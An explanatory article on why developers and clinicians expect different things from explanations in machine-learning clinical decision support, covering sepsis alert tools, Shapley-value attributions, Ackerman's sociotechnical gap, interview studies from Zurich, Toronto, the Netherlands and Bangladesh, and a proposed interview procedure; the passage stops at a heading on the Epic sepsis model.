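# The gap between developers and clinicians in machine-learning decision support, and the frameworks proposed to close it

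## Decision-support systems, explanations and the sociotechnical gap

A clinical decision support system is software that gives doctors, nurses and other clinicians predictions, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. The earliest systems, in the late 1950s, followed rules that people wrote by hand, but many current ones use machine learning. Developers (data scientists, software engineers and interface designers) fit a model to past patients' records, and the model estimates how likely a new patient is to have a disease or get worse. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into a back end, which runs the model on the patient's record, and a front end, the screen where clinicians see the result, sometimes with an explanation.

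### One prediction, from record to decision

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of COMPOSER, a tool for predicting sepsis, in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis kills roughly 11 million people a year, and treatment works better the earlier it starts.

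Once an hour, software pulls the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and current medicines from the electronic health record. Hospital staff are responsible for those entries, which are the model's only input. A neural network converts them into a score for the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from those of the patients in the training set, the tool returns "indeterminate" instead of a score. The developers added this safeguard against typing errors and unfamiliar cases.

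Someone also has to choose the score at which an alert fires. The San Diego team set it to catch 80% of sepsis cases, and in earlier work only about one alert in five was correct at that setting. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient above the threshold, an alert appears with the main factors behind the score. The nurse can respond that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately, who then decides what to do. Nurses chose to notify the doctor for over half the alerts, so if the one-in-five rate held in live use, most of those notifications were for patients who were not developing sepsis. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, which here means overriding many of the alerts.

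Responsibility for a tool continues after launch. The team watched a dashboard for odd shifts in the input data, checked the tool's accuracy every two weeks and had a plan to retrain the model if accuracy fell too far. In the five months after launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with a statistical projection of 11.4% based on earlier data. This before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and the fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

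Other hospitals buy their model and share responsibility for it with the vendor. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the vendor fixed the model's architecture and inputs, while the hospital system matched those inputs to its own records and retrained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. A bad prediction could come from either side's work. The scores ran from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, though many people would read it that way. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 review, found that the literature deals inconsistently with who should receive an alert and what score should prompt escalation.

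In the United States, the law ties regulation partly to whether the clinician can check the software's reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the conditions under which software is not regulated as a medical device. One is that the software must be meant to let professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. A legal commentary in the National Law Review notes that tools for time-critical decisions still run a higher risk of counting as devices. A sepsis alert seems to be a clear example.

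### Kinds of explanation

Model interpretability is the degree to which a person can trace a model's calculation. Anyone willing to make the effort can do this for a short decision tree or a linear formula with a few terms, so these models need no separate explanation. People cannot trace a neural network with thousands of weights in this way, so developers add a post hoc explanation, a second calculation that they run after training to account for what the model did. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. The approximation can be wrong, a risk that does not arise when the reader has the model itself. Some authors reserve "interpretable" for models that people can read directly and "explainable" for those with added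 explanations, but *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Model Documentation in Translational Science* found the two words used interchangeably in the literature it reviewed.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why a particular patient has a high score at a particular hour. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole set of patients, such as which inputs matter most on average. Local explanations are the obvious choice at the bedside, and all 31 studies that Gambetti and colleagues surveyed used at least one local method. Global explanations are more useful to a developer looking for faults or a hospital deciding whether to adopt the tool.

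Most explanations in clinical tools take one of a few forms. A feature attribution scores each input by how much it raised or lowered the output. An image heat map colours the parts of a scan that most affected the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, for example that the alert would not have fired if the patient's heart rate had been 90. The most common method in the survey was SHAP, a feature attribution method that appeared in 12 of the 31 studies.

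### Shapley values for two inputs

SHAP rests on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the thing to divide is the difference between the model's prediction for this patient and a baseline, the prediction it would make knowing nothing about the patient. For an input *i*, the Shapley value is

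$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any subset that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when it has only the inputs in *S*. The bracket is the change in expected output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction when *i* is added, taken over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time.

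Suppose a model predicts risk from blood levels of lactate, which tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen, and creatinine, which tends to rise when the kidneys are failing. The baseline risk is 0.20. The model gives 0.35 with the patient's lactate alone, 0.25 with creatinine alone, and 0.50 with both. The two inputs can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Lactate adds | Creatinine adds |
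|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 |
| Creatinine first | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Lactate receives 0.20 and creatinine 0.10, which sum to the 0.30 difference between the baseline and the prediction. Alone, lactate raises the predicted risk by 0.15 and creatinine by 0.05. The remaining 0.10 appears only when the model has both results, and the formula splits it equally between them. A clinician who sees "lactate +0.20" on a screen cannot tell that a quarter of that figure depends on the creatinine result.

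The case for this rule is that Lundberg and Lee proved it to be the only additive attribution that meets three conditions: the parts sum to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall when the model changes to give that input more effect. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, since 30 inputs have over a billion subsets, so the software usually approximates.

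The proof also leaves a choice open, because a model built for two inputs does not automatically have an output for one. To get the 0.35, a developer can average the model's predictions either over the creatinine values that tend to accompany this patient's lactate or over creatinine values from all patients, regardless of lactate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these the conditional and interventional versions and reports that specialists disagree about which to use. The conditional version can mistake association for cause, while the interventional version can test the model on combinations of values that no real patient has. When inputs are correlated, as blood tests often are, the two versions can give different charts for the same patient and model.

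### What the numbers do not say about treatment

The figure "lactate +0.20" comes from comparing the model's outputs with and without particular pieces of information, so it does not show that lowering the patient's lactate would reduce the risk by 20 points. High lactate may only be a sign of how ill the patient is. In patients with severe lactic acidosis, the drug dichloroacetate lowered lactate but did not improve survival.

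Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, construct a case where a causal reading of Shapley values is clearly wrong. A patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes after breakfast. In the made-up data, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes, yet the Shapley values show that eating more carbohydrate lowers the predicted chance of it. This is because a large breakfast can account for a high glucose reading. A healthy person would have a reading of about 129 after 110 units of carbohydrate but only about 89 after 10 units, so a reading of 129 after the smaller breakfast points to diabetes. The model is right to use carbohydrate intake for prediction, but it would be absurd to advise patients to eat more carbohydrate to avoid diabetes.

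Their remedy is a modified Shapley value that uses a causal diagram, which someone must supply because data of this sort generally cannot reveal it. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a score for the effects of interventions, likewise requires users to declare the intervention and accept standard causal assumptions, including that treated and untreated patients are comparable once the analysis accounts for their known differences. Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness as attributions when the model has learned only correlations. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, warn that a clinician who lowers creatinine on the screen and sees the risk score fall may wrongly conclude that lowering the patient's actual creatinine would reduce their risk.

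### Faithfulness and plausibility

People easily confuse faithfulness with clinical plausibility, and the breakfast example shows the difference. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Clinical plausibility is how well an output or explanation fits medical knowledge and what is known about the patient. The negative value for carbohydrate is faithful, but most doctors would find it implausible until they had worked through the reason.

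The opposite case, a plausible but false explanation, is more dangerous. For example, a model might have learned to rely on which ward ordered a test, while its explanation lists fever and high lactate. Any doctor would find that list plausible, even though it is false. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations can build unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong.

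Faithfulness and plausibility need separate checks. Someone with access to the model can test faithfulness by changing the inputs and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. LIME, an older method than SHAP, builds this in by fitting a simple model so that its outputs stay close to the complex model's for inputs near the patient's. Plausibility needs a clinician's judgement. Attributions that add up to the right total are weak evidence of either quality, since swapping the 0.20 and the 0.10 in the lactate example would leave the sum unchanged.

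### Ackerman's gap

Better explanations would still leave the sociotechnical gap, which is the distance between what people need from a system in their real work and what the technology can support. This problem predates explainable AI, the methods meant to show people why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Mark Ackerman worked in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people use computers to work together. In *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, Ackerman (2000) argued that human activity is flexible and depends on context, while computer systems are "rigid and brittle".

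Ackerman's main example was a proposed web standard for privacy. Users would specify in advance which sites could have which personal information, and the browser would apply those choices for them. Ackerman pointed out that people do not manage personal information this way. A professor may withhold his home number from students but easily make an exception for one honours student who needs a consultation. Software needs explicit categories and an explicit switch from one to another, and it works poorly when someone has not decided which category applies.

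The San Diego alert has some of this rigidity. A nurse who half suspects an infection and wants to look again in twenty minutes has no button for that. The closest option, "No infection suspected", silences the alert for eight hours.

Ackerman thought people could narrow the gap but probably not close it. He rejected the explanation that designers did not understand social life, because researchers had understood it well for years and their systems had improved, yet the gap was still wide. He could not rule out that a new technique, such as machine learning or neural networks, would solve the problem, but two decades of failed attempts made him doubt it. He expected people to adapt to the machines to some extent, but thought designers should not force them to.

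So he bases his conclusion that the gap is "unlikely to go away" on the track record, not on a proof that closing it is impossible. The argument is weaker now that software can handle ordinary language, but it still applies to a tool with a fixed list of inputs and three possible replies.

In the meantime he recommended workarounds with known trade-offs. One was software that gives advice and leaves the action to people, as decision-support tools do. He added that users must be able to judge the quality of the advice, and much of the case for explanations in clinical tools rests on that condition. In *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023) applied his argument to explainable AI. They propose to map the gap and, like him, put understanding it ahead of filling it.

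### A gap is not a quarrel between professions

The literature on clinical tools often applies Ackerman's idea of the sociotechnical gap to something different, the disagreement between developers and clinicians. Bienefeld and colleagues studied an intensive care unit in Zurich and found that developers wanted an interpretable model while clinicians wanted clinically plausible results. Their paper does not cite Ackerman. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reads the finding as a clash between two professions' ways of thinking, which is close to how the Zurich team put it. Gambetti and colleagues go further and attribute the friction between clinicians and developers to the sociotechnical gap, clinicians' preference for established practice, and differences between junior and senior staff.

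That conflates two problems, a disagreement about goals and a limit of the technology. If the developers and clinicians at a hospital agreed completely about what an explanation is for, the model would still lack any information that nobody had entered in the record, and the nurse would still have three buttons. Conversely, the two groups could still want different things even if the software could do anything asked of it. Talking can settle a disagreement about goals, but a limit of the technology calls for a workaround or an invention. Ackerman himself rejected the idea that the gap came from designers failing to understand users.

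The gap between developers and clinicians overlaps with the sociotechnical gap. Ackerman said that systems must cope with several facts of social life, including that groups in one organisation often lack shared goals and meanings. Clinicians and developers are two such groups. He also listed designing systems with their users among the measures that ease the sociotechnical gap's effects, but he called those measures palliatives.

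*Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that when machine-learning researchers claim social benefits that their systems do not deliver, the problem should not be treated as an example of Ackerman's gap. According to the paper, treating it that way suggests that enough input from society will fix the problem, and the faulty claims then escape scrutiny. Something similar can happen in a hospital. If everyone blames a tool's failure on poor communication, the response will be more meetings, even where the tool lacks information that no meeting can supply.

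## Finding out what developers and clinicians each expect of an explanation

Researchers began surveying developers and clinicians early on to find out whether they disagree about what an explanation is for. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about programs that would advise on diagnosis and treatment. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who had not. The physicians rated 15 demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important), as did 29 non-physicians on the course who worked in medical research or medical computing. The table gives seven of the 15.

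| The system should... | Physicians | Non-physicians |
|---|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 | 1.78 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 1.48 |
| simulate physicians' thinking | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | −0.26 |
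| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 0.00 |

Physicians rated explanation highest among their demands and perfect accuracy near the bottom. The non-physicians gave higher ratings but ranked the demands in almost the same order. So in 1981 the two groups already agreed that a system should explain its decisions. The ratings don't show whether they meant the same thing by that, because a doctor and a programmer can both give "explain its decisions" the top rating with quite different explanations in mind.

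Teach and Shortliffe thought doctors wanted a system that would justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms, adjust to how much the user knows, and behave as much like a human consultant as possible. They expected doctors to reject a system that gave "dogmatic" advice, however accurate it was. This was their interpretation, since the questionnaire did not compare kinds of explanation and the respondents were not judging a real system. Persuasiveness is also an awkward goal, given the white box paradox.

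### How builders' assumptions got into the systems

Shortliffe knew from experience that one explanation could serve two purposes. In the 1970s he had built MYCIN, a Stanford program that used hand-written rules to recommend treatment for infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, he added a command called RULE to help him find bugs. When MYCIN asked a question, the user could type RULE to see the rule behind it, written in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor, so they wrote a translator. Later versions let the user type WHY several times in a row to follow the reasoning up to the program's overall goal.

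MYCIN's explanations for doctors began as a debugging aid for programmers. They showed which rule the program was applying but not why the rule was medically sound. A programmer can often find a bug without knowing that reason, but a doctor who doubts the rule needs it. The MYCIN team came to see the lack of this "support knowledge" as one of the system's main weaknesses, especially in teaching, where users did not already know the rules.

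The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did extended fieldwork among people who built expert systems, programs like MYCIN that encode specialists' knowledge. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), she reports that these builders systematically left out parts of their own work when they described it, and she connects this with the selective way they gathered knowledge from experts. The builders said their systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", failing abruptly on problems outside what had been encoded. Forsythe argues that the builders' unstated assumptions were partly responsible, though they saw the fault as purely technical.

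In *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, an ethnography of an AI start-up, the staff plan to hire radiologists to label data, but one employee doubts that the company would know what to do with a radiologist full time. In the ethnographer's account, the company treated medical expertise as input for the algorithm and did not see it as central.

Forsythe also worked on a project in which fieldwork changed the design. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that explains migraine to people who have it. The builders expected patients to want textbook facts about the physiology of migraine and its drugs, and neurologists told them the same. The team then spent 70 hours watching consultations and interviewed 12 people with migraine. These people most wanted to know whether they had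 something like a stroke or a brain tumour, a fear they tended not to raise with their doctors. The textbook facts came at the bottom of the team's list of patients' concerns. The team redesigned the program to address this fear for every user.

The neurologists were as wrong as the programmers, even though they saw such patients every week. A developer who asks a senior doctor what nurses need could get an equally confident wrong answer.

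### The Zurich study

Bienefeld and colleagues followed the design of one tool for about a year in a 12-bed neurological intensive care unit at University Hospital Zurich. The tool, DCIP, was for patients who had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm. Some of these patients later develop delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI), in which part of the brain gets too little blood. DCIP predicted whether this would happen in the next 48 hours by averaging the predictions of two models. A static model used what doctors knew at admission, such as age and several standard grades of the bleed's severity. A dynamic model used laboratory results, which changed during the stay.

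The study began with an online survey of the unit's doctors and nurses, and 95 of them (89%) responded. They watched a video about the tool, DCIP, and read about a patient with ambiguous symptoms. Their intention to use DCIP averaged 6.37 out of 7. Those who expected it to be useful and easy to use were more inclined to use it, while sex, profession and years of experience made no significant difference. But nobody had used the tool yet, so their answers were based on a description of it.

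Three clinicians and three developers then held a 90-minute focus group, which showed that the unit's clinicians had no time for elaborate analysis. One senior doctor needed to know "within minutes" whether a raised score made sense and whether to order an emergency CT scan.

The team then designed a screen that gave a quick overview, with further detail for anyone who had time. For the example patient, it showed a combined risk of 0.8, alongside 0.91 from the static model and 0.72 from the dynamic model. A curve showed the risk over time. A bar chart showed each static factor's Shapley value, which is its share of the score. A heat map did the same for the laboratory results, with a lane for each result and pink for higher risk or blue for lower risk at each moment. Users could zoom in, read exact values and add raw data such as heart rate.

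Finally, the researchers held 11 interviews. Four were general conversations with clinicians and developers about explanations, without the screen. In the other seven, clinicians worked through the screen and said aloud what they made of it. The researchers drew three contrasts between clinicians and developers from the transcripts.

#### Interpretability and plausibility

The developers thought an explanation should help clinicians "understand what the model is doing", so they had added the Shapley values. One senior doctor said the bar chart of static factors made sense, but said of the heat map, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The doctor wanted to know whether the results made sense clinically. The curve showed a high risk on 30 November, and the doctor wanted to know what the staff had done that day and whether the patient went on to develop DCI. The doctor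 also wanted to know whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull.

Bienefeld and colleagues conclude that clinicians found Shapley values unhelpful. The evidence seems to support a narrower conclusion, because the bar chart the doctor accepted also showed Shapley values. The bar chart listed severity grades that the unit's doctors already knew, whereas the heat map tracked nine laboratory results over time. The doctor may have objected to the amount of detail in the heat map or to its unfamiliar inputs, and might have accepted a shorter chart.

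The screen also lacked the information needed to answer the doctor's questions. Scans and treatments were in a separate records system, which the developers could not connect to DCIP because of its closed design, and the paper lists no treatments among the model's inputs. So part of this apparent clash of goals came from missing information.

#### Data and patient

The developers trusted the data because, in their words, "the model chose the most relevant factors to make accurate predictions". Clinicians called the prediction "only one piece of the puzzle". One senior doctor pointed out that DCIP cannot see, hear or touch the patient, so it would not detect that a patient could no longer move an arm. A more junior doctor asked for a place on the screen to enter such findings.

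The clinicians were right to treat the score as one piece of evidence among several. The dynamic model used only blood tests, so a newly paralysed arm could not change its score. The tool was also not accurate enough to be used alone, so developers should treat the score the same way. Its AUC was 0.747, which means that, given a random patient who went on to develop DCI and another who did not, the tool would score the first higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

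#### New patterns and established knowledge

The developers valued machine learning because it could find unknown patterns, but clinicians said they would trust the tool only if it relied on established knowledge from clinical studies. One doctor was happy with the severity grades but not with a high white blood cell count raising the risk, saying "maybe it could just be a random correlation". A senior doctor had the same doubt about creatinine, a measure of kidney function, but added that if the machine was right, they would have discovered a new biomarker.

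Bienefeld and colleagues link this caution to people's tendency to look for confirmation of what they already know. The caution was also statistically sound, because the developers started with 60 candidate factors and had data on 143 patients, about 69 of whom had DCI. Even if none of the 60 factors had anything to do with DCI, an analyst who tested each at the usual 5% level would expect three to look significant. If the factors were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

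For each model, the developers kept up to ten factors that mattered most to its predictions, rather than choosing factors by significance tests. They checked the whole procedure, including this selection, on patients held out from training. This supports the overall AUC, but it doesn't show that any particular factor is a real predictor. The doctor was right to wonder about the white blood cell count, because 143 patients were too few to tell whether it was a real predictor or a chance finding.

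Still, insisting on plausibility can make a system less useful. The paper mentions an early-warning system for sepsis whose alerts had to be delayed until symptoms appeared, because clinicians did not trust it before then, and by that point an early warning has lost much of its value.

#### How much the study can support

The paper's abstract reports "112 developers and clinicians" as participants. Only four were developers: a data scientist, a product designer and two software engineers. The total appears to be the sum of 95 survey responses, six focus group participants and 11 interviews, so it probably includes some people twice.

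The study also compared clinicians' reactions to specific charts with developers' general opinions, because seven clinicians responded to a particular screen but no developer worked through it aloud. It is good evidence of what clinicians in one unit found wrong with one design, but weak evidence about developers in general.

Its recommendations also vary in strength. The researchers want future tools to include findings from physical examinations and to connect fully with the patient's record. Both changes would address clinicians' complaints, and they make sense whatever one thinks about the three contrasts. The researchers also suggest pictures of how the inputs interact in the body, comparisons with similar patients, and "what if" questions. The "what if" questions suit DCIP badly, because clinicians in the unit had little time for them and the answers would have been misleading, since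 the model had learned only correlations. The researchers recognise both problems and call for causal models that could give meaningful answers.

They also want systems to support both research into new patterns and quick checks against established knowledge, and they want clinicians to learn to switch between the two. This puts most of the work on the clinicians. It might be easier to mark each factor on the screen as established or unconfirmed, which would have answered the doctor's question about white blood cells directly. The study did not test any of these ideas.

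### What other clinicians and developers said

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten doctors at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each considered an imaginary case. In the intensive care version, an alarm warns that a patient is about to have a cardiac arrest, which the doctor had not suspected. In the emergency version, a score puts a patient who looks well in a high-risk category.

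The Toronto doctors saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. As in Zurich, they wanted the factors behind a prediction to fit evidence-based practice. But they also repeatedly asked to see which factors mattered most, and the intensive care doctors wanted to see the change in the patient that had led to the prediction. The Zurich heat map was a reasonable attempt to show that change, though a doctor there didn't want that kind of explanation.

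The hospitals and patients differed, but the method may explain much of the difference in results. Someone imagining a tool has little reason to turn down information that would take up their attention on a crowded screen. One of the Toronto questions was whether the doctor would find it helpful to see the measurements that had most influenced the model, and few people would say no to that.

The Toronto interviews also show how much clinicians differ from one another:

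- Emergency doctors wanted help deciding which patient to see first, in a place where "there are a thousand things going on at once". Intensive care doctors already knew why their patients were there and wanted to know what had changed.
- Doctors thought that examples of similar past patients could help with a difficult diagnosis, but they didn't want them in either of these hurried departments.
- One senior intensive care doctor wanted the model's equation and weights, unless the detail became too much to be useful. Another senior doctor said that people assume "somebody had already figured it out" if something is on a computer. That assumption can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.
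- A junior emergency doctor wanted to know how the model made its predictions in order to give feedback on false alarms, which is a developer's reason for wanting an explanation.

All ten doctors already knew something about machine-learning tools, so they may have been more patient with technical detail than most of their colleagues. The researchers compared the doctors' wishes with published explanation methods rather than interviewing developers.

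In a Dutch study, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their normal work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. This resembles the Zurich contrast between interpretability and plausibility.

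The Dutch clinicians seem to view established knowledge differently. They valued new insights that took account of the context, which is hard to reconcile with a general picture of clinicians trusting only what they already know. The two findings are compatible if clinicians welcome a new idea but want a reason to believe it, as the Zurich doctor who wondered about creatinine did.

The Dutch paper also found that clinicians' needs depended on their role and setting. The Toronto interviews support this, but the reanalysis on its own is modest evidence. It covers 16 people, and the researchers interpreted the interviews using theories in which knowledge is a product of its social setting, so they were likely to notice differences between settings.

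Unlike the developers in Zurich, those in Bangladesh did not seem to take data as their source of truth. Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, interviewed four developers of health apps, six experts in explainable AI and ten doctors, and surveyed 137 users of symptom-checking apps. One developer told them, "As developers, we don't trust AI fully; we verify." Another thought AI had not reached the level of an expert doctor. The developers had also put little effort into interpretability, and one admitted that "explainability-focused work was not done".

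The doctors in the study wanted a short, ranked list of likely diagnoses, with reasons and links to guidelines. One of them pointed out that a doctor who doesn't already know a topic can't judge whether the AI's answer about it is right, and changing the format can't solve that problem.

The Bangladeshi study is only indirect evidence about hospital tools, because the apps it examined are for patients. The lead researcher recruited the interviewees through professional contacts and referrals and coded the interviews alone. Islam and colleagues estimate that their four developers represent 30% to 40% of the country's active teams, but there is no register to check this against.

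Across these studies, developers and clinicians agree that explanations matter. The Bangladeshi developers and doctors both wanted medical professionals to check the AI's recommendations. Developers and clinicians also have reasons to want to know where a model fails. The Toronto doctors said they could accept an inaccurate model if they understood why it fell short, and a developer needs the same information to fix it. Much of the disagreement appears only when people have to decide what a particular screen should show.

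### Why the expectations differ

Developers and clinicians work under different conditions, which could produce much of the difference in what they expect of an explanation even if both groups had the same professional mindset.

Developers and clinicians have different tasks. A developer needs to find out how a model behaves over many patients and whether it has learned spurious patterns, while a clinician has to decide whether to order a scan for one patient. A heat map of nine laboratory results can help the developer look for a fault in the model, but it doesn't help the clinician much with the decision about the scan.

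Training also shapes what doctors expect. Medicine teaches them to look for evidence from clinical studies, and the Toronto doctors wanted models to follow a similar process. The Stanford course was a small test of whether teaching clinicians about computing brings the two sides together. Afterwards, the doctors reported knowing 25.5 computing concepts on average, up from 15.0, but they were also harder to satisfy. Their average rating over all 15 demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, close to the non-physicians' 0.81, and the order of the demands stayed the same. Only half of the participants filled in the second questionnaire, so the result is shaky.

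Clinicians can also have less time than developers to study an explanation. The senior doctor in Zurich had minutes to read a chart that a developer could spend an afternoon on, because patients with this kind of bleed can get worse quickly. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that showing counterfactual explanations or similar patients only adds to the mental load in intensive care when someone has to act fast.

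Liability also falls unevenly on developers and clinicians. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* says doctors must understand a program's advice partly because they are morally and legally responsible for their actions. The Toronto doctors' wish to justify themselves fits this. The clinicians in Mingels and Penders largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a tool's errors. One Bangladeshi doctor refused to be liable for AI advice "without proper validation".

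There is less evidence about how developers see liability. Islam and colleagues report that developers also disclaim responsibility, but the developer they quote had a narrower worry, that a "doctor" offering advice through an app might be an impostor.

The two groups also measure success differently. In *Anticipating the Second Decade* (1984), Shortliffe and Clancey listed seven things a system's developers should demonstrate: a need for the system, expert-level decisions, ease of use, acceptance by doctors, an effect on how doctors manage patients, a benefit to those patients, and value for money. They wrote that most systems "have been assessed only at step 2", the quality of the decisions, which was usually what the developers cared about most. The Dutch experts' interest in performance figures suggests that this focus has lasted.

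Clinicians judge a tool differently from developers. In Toronto, doctors' continued use of a tool depended on whether it kept being right about their own patients. An alert that is correct by the developer's definition can still be a nuisance if it calls for no action. A run of such alerts could lead clinicians to stop using the tool, even though its AUC hasn't changed.

None of these studies can separate the causes, because developers and clinicians differ in all five respects at once. A researcher could begin to separate these causes by giving developers a patient's record, five minutes and a decision to defend to a senior doctor. If the developers then ignored the heat map too, their mindset was probably not the reason they had wanted it.

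### A procedure for interviewing both groups

A team can find out what its developers and clinicians expect without a large study. Tonekaboni and colleagues conducted their ten interviews in three weeks, and each took 45 to 60 minutes. The procedure below combines the think-aloud method from Zurich with several questions from Toronto, and has developers as well as clinicians sit in front of the screen. None of the studies tried this combination, so a team should pilot it on two or three people first.

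1. **Choose people by role.** Include nurses as well as junior and senior doctors, from every department that will receive the output. Don't let one enthusiastic doctor speak for the rest. Most development teams are small enough to interview everyone, including the interface designer.
2. **Prepare one screen and three past cases.** Use real patients with their identities removed. In one case the tool should be right for familiar reasons. In another, an unfamiliar factor should drive the score, like the white blood cells in Zurich. In the third the tool should be wrong. Don't reveal which is which.
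3. **Interview people separately.** A junior doctor may not contradict a senior one in a group, and a clinician may be too polite to criticise a chart in front of the person who made it.
4. **Set a realistic time limit.** Ask each person to think aloud while deciding what to do about the patient, in the time the ward would really allow. Then let them explore the screen freely, and note what they look at only when they have time to spare. Developers should do the same task as if they were responsible for the patient. They may not know the medicine, but they can still show which parts of the screen they turn to.
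5. **Ask both groups the same questions**, in the same words.

Before showing the screen:

- What would you need to know before acting on a risk score for this patient?
- What do you look at now to judge how a patient like this will do?

With the screen in view:

- What does this number mean, and what would you do next?
- Which item on the screen affected your decision? Which would you remove?
- Does anything look wrong or surprising? What would convince you that it was right?
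- What would you want to know about this patient that isn't here?
- Would it change your decision to know how certain the model is in this case?
- If the decision turned out badly, who would have to answer for it, and what would that person need to be able to show?

At the end:

- Of everything we have discussed, which one addition would be most useful?
- What do you think the other group will say to that question?

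It's better to ask people what they would remove than whether they would find something helpful, because almost any extra information sounds helpful. The last question checks each group's assumptions about the other. If the developers predict that clinicians will ask for more detail about the model, but the clinicians ask for a record of the day's treatments, the team has found an assumption like the one about migraine patients before building anything that depends on it.

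The answers can be recorded in a table with one row for each item on the screen, in people's own words as far as possible. Three rows might look like this, using material from Bienefeld and colleagues. The developers' column draws on their general remarks because they did not work through the screen.

| Item | Clinicians | Developers | Kind of disagreement | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High white blood cell count raises the risk | Could be a random correlation | The model chose the most relevant factors | About a fact | Test the factor on patients from another hospital |
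| Combined score of 0.8 | Takes no account of a paralysed arm | Data are the most reliable source | About missing information | Add examination findings, or state on the screen that the score omits them |
| Heat map of laboratory results | Too much detail; what did we do that day? | Clinicians must understand the model | About purpose | Move it to a developers' view and try a timeline of scans and treatments |

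The fourth column matters most, because each kind of disagreement needs a different response. More data can settle a disagreement about a fact. If information is missing, the team should change the tool or add a warning about its limits. If people want an explanation for different purposes, the team may need two screens and shouldn't argue about which group is right.

The study team should note each speaker's role next to the comment and should not merge the clinicians' answers into a single view. If emergency doctors want a factor on the screen and intensive care doctors want it removed, developers can't resolve that disagreement just by listening to clinicians. Two people should sort the comments independently and then compare their results, since a single coder's expectations can easily shape the outcome. Developers and clinicians should then review the table together, and each group should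 correct its own column before anyone decides what to change.

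## Recognising when a mismatch of expectations is why a tool goes unused

Interviews can show that developers and clinicians want different things from a tool, but not that this is why the tool goes unused. Clinicians also ignore tools that are inaccurate or slow to open, or that add one more task at the end of a shift. To conclude that mismatched expectations are the cause, a team needs evidence linking them to what clinicians did.

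A tool can go unused in several ways. Clinicians may never open it, which shows up in usage logs. They may open it and reject its advice, which raises the override rate, the share of recommendations they decline. Or they may read the advice and do what they were already going to do, which neither measure detects. A doctor who has already decided to give fluids, and then sees a recommendation to give fluids, looks in the logs like someone who follows the tool.

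A mismatch of expectations can leave a tool unused in at least five ways. The tool may predict something clinicians already know, or report a risk without offering any way to act on it. Its output may arrive at the wrong time. Its explanation may raise doubts that it can't resolve. Or the developers may have measured success in a way that has little relevance to work on the ward.

### The Epic sepsis model

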